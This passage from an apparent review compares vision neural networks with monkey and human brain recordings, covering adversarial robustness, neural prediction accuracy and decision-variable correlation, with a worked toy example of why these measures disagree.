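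*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* found that adversarial training made models of human fMRI responses to images more robust but less accurate at predicting those responses. The closely related *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* compared models that all predicted responses to new photographs well. Their sensitivity to attacks with an L∞ budget of 3/255 varied much more than their accuracy (normalised variances of 0.025 and 0.002). Robustness can therefore distinguish models with similar accuracy, but a more robust model doesn't necessarily predict responses to ordinary photographs better.

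### Agreement image by image

A network might predict the responses of individual neurons well and still separate categories differently from the brain. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, with recordings of about 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two macaques. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects from eight categories on naturalistic backgrounds.

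For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues reduced the network's activations or the monkey's neural responses to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the two categories. An image's position along this direction, called its decision variable, measures how car-like or boat-like the image is for that observer, whether network or monkey. They correlated two observers' decision variables within each category. Two observers can both tell every car from every boat and still have a correlation of zero, if the cars that are more boat-like for one are no more boat-like than other cars for the other.

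Noise lowers such correlations, so the researchers split each observer's neurons or units in half and divided the correlation between observers by a measure of how well the halves correlated. If the correlation between observers is 0.2 and the halves correlate at 0.8 for one observer and 0.5 for the other, the corrected value is 0.2 / √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32.

| Observers compared | Average corrected correlation |
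|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard-trained networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets and the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Nine adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| The adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks agree more with one another, consistent with some earlier evidence of convergence, but it did not make them agree more with the monkeys. Among the 43 standard-trained networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed less with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). So neither accuracy nor robustness seems to make networks separate these categories more like monkeys do.

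The target of 0.57 is uncertain because it comes from only two monkeys, but the networks fall far short of it. The method also assumes that the brain reads out categories along the best straight direction. This could not be confirmed from the monkeys' behaviour because they viewed the images passively.

### Why the measures disagree

These findings can all be true of the same networks. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's outline, s. One unit in a standard-trained network computes s + 5p, where p measures a fine pattern that never appears in photographs. The corresponding unit in a robust network computes s alone. On photographs, p is zero and both units output s, so both predict the neuron perfectly.

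Now suppose we use each network to find the change of L2 size 1 that raises its unit's activation most. The robust network's change raises s by 1, so the neuron's response also rises by 1. The standard network's change raises p by 0.98 and s by only 0.2, so its unit's activation rises by 5.1 but the neuron's response rises by 0.2. The standard network is therefore much worse at steering the neuron, as Prince and colleagues found, although both networks predict the neuron's responses to photographs equally well.

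Whether the networks agree with the monkey on categories depends on which feature separates the categories most cleanly in each. Suppose both networks also have a unit for texture, and texture separates cars from boats most cleanly in their activations, while outline does so in the monkey's IT. If outline and texture are unrelated among cars, the networks' decision variables will be unrelated to the monkey's. The regression doesn't reveal this mismatch, because it can give the outline unit all the weight and ignore the texture unit. Removing the network's response to p doesn't change the mismatch either.

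The kind of attack used in training may matter too. Guo's and Gaziv's models were trained against L2 attacks. Qian's nine networks were probably trained against L∞ attacks, since they came from RobustBench, which ranks ImageNet networks by their resistance to those attacks. Measuring decision variables in the networks that Prince and colleagues used would help separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the training.

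Researchers could also record IT responses to metamers. If a late-stage metamer of a bear photograph evoked a very different IT response from the photograph, the network would be insensitive to something that IT neurons encode. But the nearly imperceptible changes that Gaziv and colleagues made to images also strongly altered IT responses, so a difference in IT alone doesn't establish that people would see a different object. The experiment would also need to test whether people recognize the same images.
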